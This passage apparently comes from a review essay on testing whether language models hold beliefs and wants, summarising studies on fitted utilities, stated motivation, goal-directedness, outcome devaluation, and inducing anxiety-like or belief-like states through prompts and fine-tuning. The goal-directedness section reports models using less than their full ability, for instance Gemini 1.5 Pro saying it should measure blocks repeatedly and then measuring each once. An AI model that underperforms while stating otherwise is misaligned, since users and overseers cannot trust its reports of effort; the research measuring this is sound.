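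But the language model also read the reasoning before every answer. A revised version of the rival explanation is therefore still possible, in which the answers agree because they respond to the same case and the same reasoning. The extrapolation explanation also predicts this agreement, since people who have just argued that a player is a werewolf usually go on to vote against that player. It remains unclear whether the language model works out one estimate from the text and uses it for every answer, or reaches each answer separately. Questions and answers alone may not distinguish these possibilities, which is one reason to look inside the network.

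Wilder asks whether the belief, if there is one, belongs to the weights, to the weights together with a set of instructions, or to a whole conversation. The branching results are more informative about this question. Answers that followed different reasoning still predicted each other to some extent, so conversations with the same language model seem to start from similar beliefs, which then diverge as the language model reasons. For a judgement as uncertain as who is a werewolf, "DeepSeek believes" therefore loosely describes an average over many conversations, much as Chalmers's proposal about separate quasi-agents would suggest. Both language models in this experiment were much weaker than the strongest available, and reasoning might change a stronger one's beliefs less.

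*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) also found that probabilities collected in separate conversations often broke basic rules, while the stronger language models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue. But within a dialogue, a language model can read its earlier answers and make later ones fit them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) found that when a language model repeatedly took in its own answers, its probabilities drifted at first and then settled. Some of the coherence within a conversation may therefore develop through rereading rather than being present from the start.

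A single number also leaves out how much evidence supports a belief. Someone who has seen a coin land heads 3 times in 4 flips and someone who has seen 300 heads in 400 might both say the chance of heads is 75%, and make the same bets on the next flip. If each then saw ten tails in a row, the share of heads would be 21% for the first person and 73% for the second. The 16 questions would not distinguish these people, although the two would respond very differently to new evidence.

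*Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) includes prompts that could separate such cases. Some give a probability from a source that has been accurate 95% of the time, and others give the same probability from a source that has been accurate 55% of the time. Changing the branching experiment in a similar way, so that the same reasoning comes from either a reliable or an unreliable adviser, would test the rival explanation. A language model that only continues the text should follow both advisers about equally, while one that treats the reasoning as evidence should discount the unreliable adviser. In the second case, the model's stated probability should also predict how far its bets and decisions move.

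## Testing whether language models have wants and goals

The bets and screening decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study supplied the goals, such as winning points or not missing a sick patient. A language model could hold a steady belief about the patient and answer every question well without wanting anything. Wants therefore need separate tests, and a system without wants can pass some of these much more easily than others. The easiest to pass is asking a language model how motivated it is, and the hardest is removing the value of an outcome after the system has learned to get it.

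### Stated motivation and effort

In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 small tasks. The tasks ranged from explaining code to counting from 1 to a billion. In separate conversations, the five models did the tasks, and another language model graded the work. The five models also chose between the two tasks in each of 1,500 pairs.

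Several results would have counted against motivation. Systems trained to be helpful might have answered 100 every time, given a different number when asked again, or given numbers unrelated to anything else they did. None of this happened. Repeated ratings correlated at 0.88. Ratings given before a task correlated at 0.33 with the overall grade and 0.31 with apparent effort, and when a system chose the same task twice, it had rated that task about 12 points higher than the other. (The choices cost the systems nothing, because the researchers stopped them before they began the work.)

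But the task itself could produce all these correlations. For example, people call counting to a billion tedious, and no chatbot will finish it. A system that repeated what people say about tasks, and did badly at the impossible ones, would also show a correlation between its ratings and its grades. The kind of task alone accounted for 68% of the variation in ratings.

A more informative test keeps the task the same and changes the reason for doing it. The researchers put ten different prefaces in front of the tasks, one of which promised a $1,000 reward. The encouraging prefaces reliably raised the models' stated motivation ratings, but their effect on the work varied with the preface and the language model. If the ratings measured something that drives effort, whatever raises them should usually improve the work too, so this result is the closest the study comes to a failed prediction.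 Discouraging prefaces lowered both the ratings and the quality of the work, but one of them included the phrase "no point in trying hard", and the models may simply have followed this as an instruction.

Nahum and colleagues also asked 162 people to guess how motivated a typical person, or a typical AI system, would be to do 60 of the tasks. The language models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with the guesses about people and 0.39 with the guesses about AI. The two sets of guesses together accounted for 43% of the variation in the ratings. This is what the extrapolation explanation predicts. For example, the language models reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, something people often say they would enjoy, even though a chatbot cannot do it.

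### Fitting utilities to choices

Economists usually trust people's choices more than their statements. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two possible states of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers drew the pairs from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders.

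They then looked for a number for each outcome, its utility, that would reproduce the choices. In their equation, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ²:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

The function Φ comes from the bell curve and turns a difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 84% and 2 gives 98%. In a small example, every variance is one half, so the square root is 1, and a language model has compared two of three possible pairs.

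| Pair | How often it picks the first | Difference in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a child or property rights for AI | 84% (observed) | 1.0 |
| Property rights for AI or a parrot | 69% (observed) | 0.5 |
| Saving a child or a parrot | 93% (predicted) | 1.5 |

Utilities of 0 for the parrot, 0.5 for property rights and 1.5 for the child fit the two observed pairs and predict that the language model will prefer the child to the parrot. If it preferred the parrot instead, its preferences would run in a circle, and no three numbers could reproduce them. With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 pairs but only about a thousand numbers to adjust, so the fit can easily fail. For the largest language models the fit was good, and fewer than 1% of the triplets Mazeika and colleagues sampled formed a circle. When these models answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named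 their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

The best-known finding is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The researchers fitted the utility of saving N lives in each country with a curve, a ln N + b, and calculated the ratio from the two curves rather than asking the model for it. If a is 1 for both countries, a ratio of ten requires b to be only about 2.3 (ln 10) higher for Japan. Increasing or decreasing that difference by 0.7 would change the ratio to about 20 or 5. The ratio is therefore much less certain than the direction of the preference.

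A good fit doesn't show that a utility causes the choices. If a program always picked the option with more letters, its choices would never be circular, and a utility fitted to some of them would predict the rest, because the number of letters would serve as the utility. But the program wouldn't want anything. Mazeika and colleagues can rule out a rule this crude, because GPT-4o's utilities stayed much the same when they translated the questions into six other languages. But a system that had learned from its training text how highly people generally rate each outcome, and picked the higher-rated one, would also pass that check. Answering "A" also doesn't bring about the chosen outcome, such as a child's recovery, and the prompt doesn't say that it will, so the choices are closer to opinions than to actions chosen for their results.

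### Preferences that move with the question

When GPT-4o had no clear preference between two outcomes, it often favoured whichever was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured B. Mazeika and colleagues average over the two orders, so a system that answers "A" both times counts as choosing each outcome half the time, and the equation treats it as indifferent. Averaging is sensible if the letter only breaks ties, but a system that answered "A" to every question without reading the options would also come out as indifferent between all 500 outcomes. Wording can matter too. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of film preferences, cites earlier work in which language models' scores for cultural values changed considerably with the format and phrasing of the questions.

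Averaging over conversations can also hide the fact that a model ranks outcomes differently in different conversations. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) examines this possibility. Suppose a system ranks three outcomes X, Y, Z in a third of its conversations, Y, Z, X in another third and Z, X, Y in the rest. Each ranking is coherent, but over all the conversations X beats Y two times in three, Y beats Z two times in three, and Z beats X two times in three. A cycle in the averages is therefore weak evidence that the system has no preferences within a conversation. It is stronger evidence against treating "GPT-4o" as having one set of wants across all its conversations.

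*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) varied how attractive the options were. Someone who prefers a week's holiday to a new bicycle should also prefer two weeks' holiday to the bicycle. The researchers took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering*, wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive, and compared every version with 30 unrelated outcomes. A more attractive version should be chosen over the same unrelated outcome at least as often as a less attractive one.

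On average, only 59.5% of these sequences never went backwards. The models could usually identify the better version of an outcome, picking it about 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly. Larger models were not reliably more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 kept the order in 41.3% of sequences and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini in 54.1%. Letting the models reason first raised these figures to 58.6% and 74.3%.

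The measure is strict because a single dip anywhere in seven steps counts as a failure, but it is also too lenient because a sequence that never changes passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80.1%, but its choices showed a reliable upward trend in only 58% of sequences, the lowest share of any system. A flat sequence may be reasonable, for example if even the least attractive version beats its rival, or it may come from a system that ignores the improvement. The variation in failures by topic is more informative. Without reasoning, the systems kept the order in 68% of sequences about life and species but only 38% of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the language models may be reproducing disagreements in their training text, which is roughly what the extrapolation explanation predicts.

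Economic games give a clearer picture of how a fitted preference can depend on the prompt. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a US Federal Reserve working paper, had freely available language models divide a sum between themselves and another party who could not refuse. Most divided it nearly evenly. The researchers fitted an equation by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, in which people dislike unequal results. For a player who keeps at least half, it is:

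utility = own share − k × (own share − other's share)

With $10 to divide, an even split is worth 5 to the player and keeping everything is worth 10 − 10k. The player should split evenly if k is above one half and keep everything if it is below. The estimates of k suggested that the language models disliked inequality more than people usually do in such experiments. But when the researchers presented the same decision as a currency exchange, the models kept more.

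That shift need not be incoherent. Fairness gives a player no reason to share if the new wording hides the person who would benefit. It is harder to excuse the systematic differences that appeared when the prompt changed from the first to the third person. Cook and colleagues also found signs in the systems' written reasoning that they recognised the games from the economics literature. In that case k may partly measure what a language model has read about fair play. (The paper says that language models don't want anything because they aren't sentient, but a want in the sense used here doesn't require sentience.)

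### Whether preferred outcomes improve the work

If a utility measures a want, a language model should work harder for a high-utility outcome than for a low-utility one. Zhou and Ackerman tested this on seven language models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026). They first fitted utilities to each model's choices about saving people of different nationalities or religions, saving animals, and adopting policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit.

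Each system then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated texts from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that system's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three other language models, which did not see the promise, judged which piece was better.

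| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first piece |
|---|---|
| High-utility or low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| With or without a plea to work hard | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" or told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The utilities made no detectable difference. The interval around 51.2% runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, and none of the 28 combinations of system and task showed a reliable effect. The plea to work hard had a reliable effect in 25 of the 28, so the systems could do better and the judges could notice. The utilities still made no detectable difference when the systems were allowed to reason before writing an essay.

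The models might have worked equally hard for every promised outcome because all of them were worth having, just as a doctor who would sooner save one patient than another still treats both properly. But that wouldn't explain why a high-utility outcome produced no better work than a similar prompt that promised nothing. The models might also have doubted that the sponsor existed. They evidently didn't ignore the promise altogether, since harmful outcomes made their work worse, but the researchers had picked harms that developers had probably trained these models to avoid, so the worse work could have been a half-hearted refusal. Researchers could test whether doubt about the sponsor explains the results by asking each model how likely the sponsor was to keep the promise, and then promising the outcome through a source the model trusted.

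The evidence so far suggests that these utilities summarise answers to one kind of question and aren't wants that drive the writing. They may still predict other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues in which language models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, though the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

### How much of its ability a system uses

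The plea to work hard improved the writing, so the language models had not been doing their best before. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured such shortfalls. They define goal-directedness as:

(actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Estimating what its abilities allow is difficult, so the researchers split a job into parts and tested each one separately.

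In one task, the system had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement was off by about 10%. In a separate test, the system only had to report the height of one block, and the researchers recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it measured as tallest. Suppose this simulated builder averages 17 cm, random pairs average 15 cm, and the system's real towers average 16.5 cm. The system's goal-directedness is then (16.5 − 15) / (17 − 15), or 0.75. A system that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow.

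Most of the eight language models scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full use of their abilities. They all took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was one step in a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, then measured each one only once. The models ranked similarly across tasks, and their ranking roughly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which suggests that the score measures more than skill at one puzzle.

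This test can refute more than the earlier ones, because if a system clearly has an ability and doesn't use it, that is evidence that it isn't pursuing the goal. However, Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained language models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a system that skimps on measuring may be pursuing a different goal. To avoid explaining every failure this way, researchers would have to name the competing goal in advance and show that effort rises when that goal no longer applies.

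A high score is also inconclusive, because a program that measured every block twenty times, whatever the job, would build excellent towers by routine. The goal also comes from the prompt, so the score can't show whether a system has any wants of its own. The language models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning systems were hard to test because they often made up the environment's replies. The scores are therefore a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, but the same procedure would work on any job that divides into parts.

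### Seeking a goal or following a rule

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) directly compares a routine and a goal as explanations of the same behaviour, the movement of a triangle around a small maze with four coloured balloons. A "device" reacts only to the kind of square in front of it and to its last move. With six kinds of square and four moves, there are 24 possible situations, and a device has a usual response to each. An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, with occasional mistakes.

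The method calculates how probable the observed path is under each explanation, averaged over all the devices or all the agents. These averages are the model evidence described earlier. If D is the average for devices, G the average for agents, and both explanations start with equal odds, then:

P(agent) = G / (G + D)

| Path | Favoured explanation | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in a circle for 25 steps | Device | over 200 million to 1 |
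| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 900 to 1 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

In the last row, the device explanation won although the triangle was following no rule. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a second. The agent explanation won by an enormous margin when the researchers allowed the agent to switch goals, but the device explanation would have won by almost as much if they hadn't. A coding agent that switches goals could similarly look like a rule-follower to a tester who had allowed it only one goal.

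The method avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only because Orseau and colleagues chose four possible goals beforehand. They also consider a version that includes every possible program and gives shorter programs more weight. The devices then include a program that works out what any given agent would do, and adding this program to an agent's description produces a device that acts the same way. If the program is c bits long, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed about 2ᶜ, however long anyone watches. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way even in principle, because there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent.

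An agent in this sense needn't contain anything that represents a goal. One of Orseau and colleagues' examples is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that picks a move without looking ahead. It only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. For a language model, the device explanation would have to be a strong version of the extrapolation explanation. One candidate is an earlier version of the same system, trained only to predict text and given the same prompt. If this earlier version predicted an agent's actions as well as a fitted goal did, the goal would not improve the predictions.

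### Making the outcome worthless

An agent and a device can take the same path to a balloon, but they should behave differently once the balloon is worth nothing. Outcome devaluation experiments in rats and people are based on this idea. Schulz and Scheuber have designed a version for AI agents to find out which theory of compulsion a machine can reproduce, but the same experiment would also test for wants.

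An agent learns by trial and error which response to each cue earns a reward. One copy gets brief training and an identical copy gets much more. The experimenters then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent that it now earns nothing or by setting the outcome's reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. Finally, they let the agent respond again without feedback, as in the tests on rats.

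Suppose one command produces blue tokens and another produces green ones. After training, the first command is worth 0.9 and the second 0.5. In the separate phase, the agent handles blue tokens without using either command and learns that they are now worth nothing. A value learner that stores one number per command still has 0.9 for the first, because it hasn't used that command since. With an inverse temperature of 5, it chooses that command 88% of the time. A planner calculates the command's value from the new value of blue tokens, so it chooses the command only 8% of the time. Only the planner's behaviour fits the definition of a want. The green tokens are a control, because an agent that had only become less active would use both commands less.

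Telling the agent that blue tokens are worthless is a weaker test than changing their value without telling it. A language model has read many stories in which people stop working for worthless things, and may imitate them. It may also take the remark as a hint about what the experimenter wants. An unannounced change avoids both problems, but only if the agent hasn't seen a description of the experiment's design.

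If the agent keeps responding, the cause could be a goal-directed deficit (here, a weak record of which response brings which outcome) or an excess of habit. Both have been suggested as causes of compulsions.

| Test | Goal-directed deficit predicts | Excess habit predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Compare brief with long training | Keeps responding after either | Keeps responding only after long training |
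| Ask which response earns which outcome | Poor knowledge | Good knowledge |
| Silence the link from cue to response | Still keeps responding | Stops responding for the worthless outcome |

Machines would help with the first test. Extra practice has not reliably strengthened habits in people, but experimenters can train machines for far longer.

The first two tests are weaker for language models, which could reproduce textbook descriptions of how habits form. Schulz and Scheuber therefore suggest asking other language models to predict the results beforehand. They would also give an untrained copy the training history as text, to see whether reading about the training has the same effect as going through it. The third test is harder to explain away because silencing a link changes the network but not the text, so a difference in the text can't explain a change in the response. But researchers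 must be able to find the link and separate it from whatever handles goals, and an agent's network may not allow this.

Schulz and Scheuber propose this experiment but do not run it. Among the studies above, Everitt and colleagues come closest with a prompt telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother". Gemini then built worse towers, as we would expect if it had been building them for the result. But the prompt devalued the whole task and also discouraged effort. A fairer test would ask for two towers, mention in passing that nobody will use one of them, and check whether the agent measures blocks carefully only for the other tower.

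## Experiments that try to give a language model a belief or a mood

The test with two towers is meant to detect a want that a system may already have. Some researchers instead try to make a language model anxious, helpless, addicted to gambling or convinced that it is incompetent. Unlike a psychiatrist with a patient, they can then compare the altered model with an unaltered copy.

Schulz and Scheuber distinguish three ways of inducing a state. With *description*, the system gets text that names or shows the state, such as a frightening story, an instruction to play an anxious person or training examples of anxious replies. With *consequences*, it gets the results of its own actions, such as rewards that arrive whatever it does, and no text mentions the state. With *perturbation*, the experimenter changes the network's weights or activations directly.

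Two of these routes can produce the same response under one condition and different responses under another. Schulz and Scheuber cite an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which some people received a shock after seeing a face, some watched another person receive one, and some only heard that the face meant a shock. All three groups showed the same fear response when they could see the face. When the face appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the people who had only heard about the shock no longer responded.

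A story's effect on the model ends with the conversation, but the effects of training can carry over into every later conversation.

### A frightening story and a questionnaire

Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, in *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire about how anxious a person feels at the moment. GPT-4 rated each of the 20 statements, such as "I am tense", from 1 to 4, so the total lies between 20 and 80. Each statement went into a separate prompt, alone, after a traumatic story of about 300 words, or after both a story and a relaxation exercise.

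| Text before each statement | Average total | What it would mean for a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No or low anxiety |
| Traumatic story | 67.8 | High anxiety |
| Traumatic story, then relaxation exercise | 44.4 | Borderline between moderate and high |

The researchers say they use "anxiety" as a metaphor for these scores. But they also conclude that emotional text affects GPT-4 negatively and suggest adding relaxation exercises to its prompts to manage its emotional state.

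Extrapolation can explain all of this. A story about an ambush followed by the words "I am tense" has an obvious continuation, and a passage about breathing slowly makes a milder answer more likely.

Schulz and Scheuber use what they call a *forecast* to measure how much this explanation accounts for. They show the same texts to language models that took no part in the experiment and ask them to predict the score of a person who had read the texts. The forecasters have to come from other developers, because a copy of GPT-4 might match GPT-4's scores simply by having the same weights. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B all predicted the direction and size of both the rise and the fall, though not the score for each combination of texts. All three said they did not know the study, but this is only a partial safeguard, since a language model can learn from a paper in training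 without being able to describe it.

Schulz and Scheuber also repeated the experiment on these three systems and GPT-4o, and the rise and the fall appeared in all four. Two results did not match the forecasts. A vacuum-cleaner manual used as a neutral text had also lowered the score in the original study, but it did not do so in the repeat. And Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell further after the relaxation exercises than any forecaster had predicted, even over repeated runs. Schulz and Scheuber do not count this as evidence of a state, but they think a study of that model's internal workings should start with this result.

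The experiment is a poor test for anything like anxiety in GPT-4, because the model should produce much the same scores with or without it. A correct forecast of those scores does not show that the state is absent. Readers could also forecast that a person caught in an ambush would be frightened, and that person really would be. A better experiment needs a measure for which human writing is a poor guide. The briefly shown face was such a measure for people who had only heard about the shock.

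The same difficulty affects a larger study by Magdalena Wekenborg and colleagues (*The Lancet Digital Health*, June 2026). They used written scenarios to induce seven emotional states in six language models, then lowered the models' ratings of those states with a mindfulness exercise. They proposed testing psychological treatments on language models before people, and TU Dresden presented the work as a possible new method for psychotherapy research. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A study shows that some AI models can simulate emotions* (2026), the neurosurgeon Héctor Aceituno Cea called the study well executed but thought it unclear whether a model reproduces a state or just plays a role well. Schulz and Scheuber point out that the mindfulness text also cut the ratings by more than half when no state had been induced. At least part of the apparent treatment effect therefore seems to come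 from putting a calm text in the prompt.

Schulz and Scheuber suggest treating such a pilot as a forecast of how patients will respond. Researchers can check that forecast against a clinical trial, and it can be useful whether or not the language model has the belief or mood.

### What 43 studies tested

Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that had applied psychiatric terms to a machine or induced a comparable state in one. The audit used three criteria, each adapted from a standard in psychiatry or a neighbouring field.

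The *cause* criterion is whether the system's history changed it. A study meets it by comparing the system with an otherwise identical copy without that history, showing a change in what the system can do or tends to do, not just in a questionnaire score, and recording whether the change persists in a new conversation.

The *alternatives* criterion is whether anything other than a process shared with people could explain the change. The main alternative is that the system is extrapolating from its training text. It may also have taken on a character from that text, a questionnaire written for people may measure something else in a machine, or the training may have done general damage.

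To meet the *correspondence* criterion, a study has to identify which human process the change matches. This means naming a theory and its rivals, and running an experiment for which they predict different results, as the experimenters did when they silenced part of the brain in rats that could end their shocks.

Forecasters need a text to read, so a forecast cannot test a state trained into the weights. For these cases Schulz and Scheuber propose a *told copy*, which is the same language model before the training, with the training examples or an account of the training history in its context. If the told copy changes in the same way as the trained model, the training may have done no more than a description would. If it does not change, the training did something extra, provided that the copy can use such descriptions in other tasks.

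| Criterion | Met | Partly met | Not tested | Contradicted by the study's own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 11 | 25 | 7 | – |
| Alternatives | 0 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Correspondence | 0 | 8 | 35 | – |

The alternatives criterion did not apply to one study. No study of a system trained on text had used a test to rule out extrapolation, because none had measured a forecast or run a told copy. This is a weaker criticism than it may seem, since Schulz and Scheuber introduced both procedures in the same paper. The 13 contradicted studies have a more serious problem. In 12 of them, a description, an instruction or a change in the content of the input was enough to reproduce at least part of the effect.

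Twenty-seven studies induced a state without testing it against extrapolation, and seven only measured systems without inducing a state. The other nine did not need the test, either because their agents had never learned from text or because the researchers had altered the network and given every version the same input.

Only three studies compared rival theories, and none reached a clear result. One compared two theories of disorganised speech in psychosis, and its results matched neither theory alone. Another compared a theory of depression as lost connections between neurons with theories centred on reward, but it counted symptoms afterwards instead of deriving each theory's predictions. The third, Schulz's preprint on helplessness, had no told copy.

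Claude Opus 5.5 rated all 43 studies from their full text and had to cite a passage for each rating. GPT-6 Astra then rated them without seeing Claude's ratings. The two models agreed on the route for 41 studies, and also for 41 on whether extrapolation was untested or inapplicable, or no state had been induced. They agreed less about the alternatives criterion, which requires more judgement and which most of the audit's conclusions depend on. No human checked the ratings, and both models could have made the same mistake. The absence of forecasts and told copies is a simpler matter of fact, so it is more reliable than the exact counts.

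### Training a language model in one belief

The audit's search covered studies up to September 2026. A month later, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, reported the strongest attempt so far to derive predictions about a language model from a clinical theory, Aaron Beck's cognitive model, on which cognitive behavioural therapy is based. In Beck's model, a core belief about oneself, such as being incapable, shapes a person's immediate thoughts, rules for living, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. Wu and colleagues reasoned that training a language model on the immediate thoughts alone should also produce the rest.

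GPT-4o wrote short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, in the voice of someone with one of six core beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of the reactions. For each belief, the researchers then trained a separate version of each of ten language models on about 343 reactions.

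They tested the results with 96 new situations, each followed by a question and six possible replies, one for each belief. The language models did not write anything. For each reply, a program calculated the average log-probability of its n tokens:

score = (1/n) × sum of ln P(token, given everything before it)

The reply with the highest score counted as the choice. Before training, the models chose any given belief 16.7% of the time on average. After training, they chose the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often at the five levels left out of training. All ten models showed the effect, although they still chose other beliefs most of the time.

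Wu and colleagues tested several rival explanations.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any training would do this | Train on neutral replies to the same situations | The belief versions chose their belief more often in all 18 comparisons in each of three language models |
| The test repeats the training text | Look at the third of test items with the smallest advantage in similarity to it | Still a shift of 15 points |
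| The training replies give the belief away | Train on the half from which it was harder to infer | A smaller shift overall, but it spread to the other levels in about the same proportion |
| The system only became gloomier or more cheerful | Compare the trained belief with the other two of the same tone | It made up 46 to 52% of those choices, where chance is 33% |

The exception was "unlovable", which raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable". Clinicians who sorted the replies without seeing the answer key also confused these two more often than any other pair of negative beliefs.

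The researchers added the option "I don't know" to factual questions and predicted that the "incapable" versions would choose it more often. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the option, the "incapable" versions gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times the probability that the "capable" versions did. In one pair the figures were 9.8% and 3.1%. The "incapable" versions were probably not just copying the phrase from their training, because it occurred in only 4 of the 343 training replies. But both versions had been trained, so part of the gap may come from the "capable" training making a model less likely to choose "I don't know".

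In every set of trained systems, "worthless" versions also stated their own needs less often than "worthy" ones, as predicted. Other predictions failed, or the effects were less specific to one belief. Training on "unlovable" had no clear effect of its own on behaviour, and several measures, such as stated confidence, changed with any negative belief.

Some other results fit poorly with calling the trained state a belief about oneself. Judgements about other people changed by about as much as judgements about the self. After training on "incapable", the scores of replies about being capable also rose relative to other positive replies, so part of the effect may be a greater tendency to talk about competence. The most serious problem is that the shift hardly depended on the situation. When the researchers subtracted each reply's score after the bare prompt "Say something", the shift in one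 language model fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief. A system that assigned such sentences a higher probability after any prompt would produce the same pattern. The "I don't know" result is harder to explain this way. But the researchers did not test whether contrary evidence changes the state, and responding to evidence is part of what makes a state a belief.

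The study does well on the audit's cause criterion. It compares identical copies and finds that behaviour changes while knowledge is held fixed. The effect persists in new conversations and in other roles, at 44 to 88% of its original size.

It does less well on alternatives, because Wu and colleagues did not test a pure told copy, which would have received only the reactions. Their closest test gave untrained language models a description of a person with the belief, sometimes followed by 8 to 32 of the training examples. These prompts also shifted choices at the untrained levels, and reproduced the effects on behaviour in 14 of 16 combinations of task and language model. The table shows how many more points of probability the "incapable" version gave to "I don't know" than the "capable" version did.

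| Language model | After training | One-sentence statement of the belief | Description of the person | Description and 16 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.8 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.8 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 11.9 | 7.0 | 13.4 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.8 | 8.5 | 8.3 | 4.4 |

Wu and colleagues take the match between prompts and training as evidence that the behaviour follows from the belief, however a system acquires it. On the audit's criteria, the same match counts against that conclusion, because a system that was only told to act a part did much the same thing. The data don't settle which reading is right. Qwen3-8B is the most promising exception to the match, since training had a large effect and the prompts had almost none. The prompts did make it state fewer needs and give up more often on hard problems, so it could use such descriptions. The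 result comes from one language model and one training run, but repeating the experiment with a proper comparison copy that is only told to act the part would take few resources.

On correspondence, the study names a theory and tests it against simpler explanations, which is more than most of the audited studies did. But the researchers acknowledge that any theory with the same divisions would fit equally well, because they built the six beliefs around Beck's three domains of worth, connection and competence. In Beck's theory, one level comes before the others and a belief has a stronger effect in situations that concern it, but the study found neither.

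Wu and colleagues also gave a shorter questionnaire to 515 adults. Those who chose one negative belief at one level were hardly more likely to choose the same belief at another level than to choose a different negative one (a difference in correlation of 0.01). The trained language models fitted the theory's divisions better than the people did, which complicates the comparison. However, the sample was not clinical and few participants had severe symptoms, so patients might show a clearer pattern.

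In *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, Milano and Marocco (2026) tried to keep descriptions of depression and paranoia out of the training text. They trained two language models to answer everyday scenarios with only the number of a depressive or paranoid option. The trained models then completed sentence openings such as "I feel" more negatively or suspiciously, which makes it less likely that they had merely learned to write gloomy replies. But the options included lines such as "I'll just bring everyone down anyway", so the training text still described these states.

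### A losing slot machine

Gambling seems to avoid the need for descriptions, because a player's wins and losses follow from its own bets. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six language models $100 each and a simulated slot machine that paid three times the bet on 30% of plays, so a player lost 10% of each bet on average. In some games every bet was $10. In others the model chose a bet between $5 and $100, and it could stop at any time. Depending on the model, 0 to 3% of games with fixed bets ended in bankruptcy, compared with 5 to 72% of games in which the model chose its bets.

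The researchers use "addiction-like" to mean only that this behaviour resembles the clinical signs of pathological gambling, such as chasing losses. They measure chasing by how much the share of the balance that a player bets rises after a loss. On average, it rose by 58% when players chose the size of their bets and by 10% when the size was fixed. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because the share rises after a loss even if the bet stays the same, and it rises more when the bet is a larger part of the balance. A player who bets $10 out of $100, loses and bets $10 again has raised the share from 10% to 11.1%, an increase of 11%. A player who does the same with $50 has doubled it, from 50% to 100%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the share can rise in this way and treat it as a measure of exposure to risk.

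Their control experiments are more informative. Larger bets alone could have caused the extra bankruptcies, so they ran games in which the fixed bet equalled the largest bet allowed in the free version. Averaged over three language models, free betting still led to 7 to 45 percentage points more bankruptcies. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B one additional freedom at a time:

| Betting rule | Bankrupt |
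|---|---|
| The game sets a $70 bet | 2% |
| The system picks one bet of up to $70 and keeps it | 5% |
| It picks a new bet of up to $70 each round | 85% |
| It picks a new bet of up to its whole balance each round | 80% |

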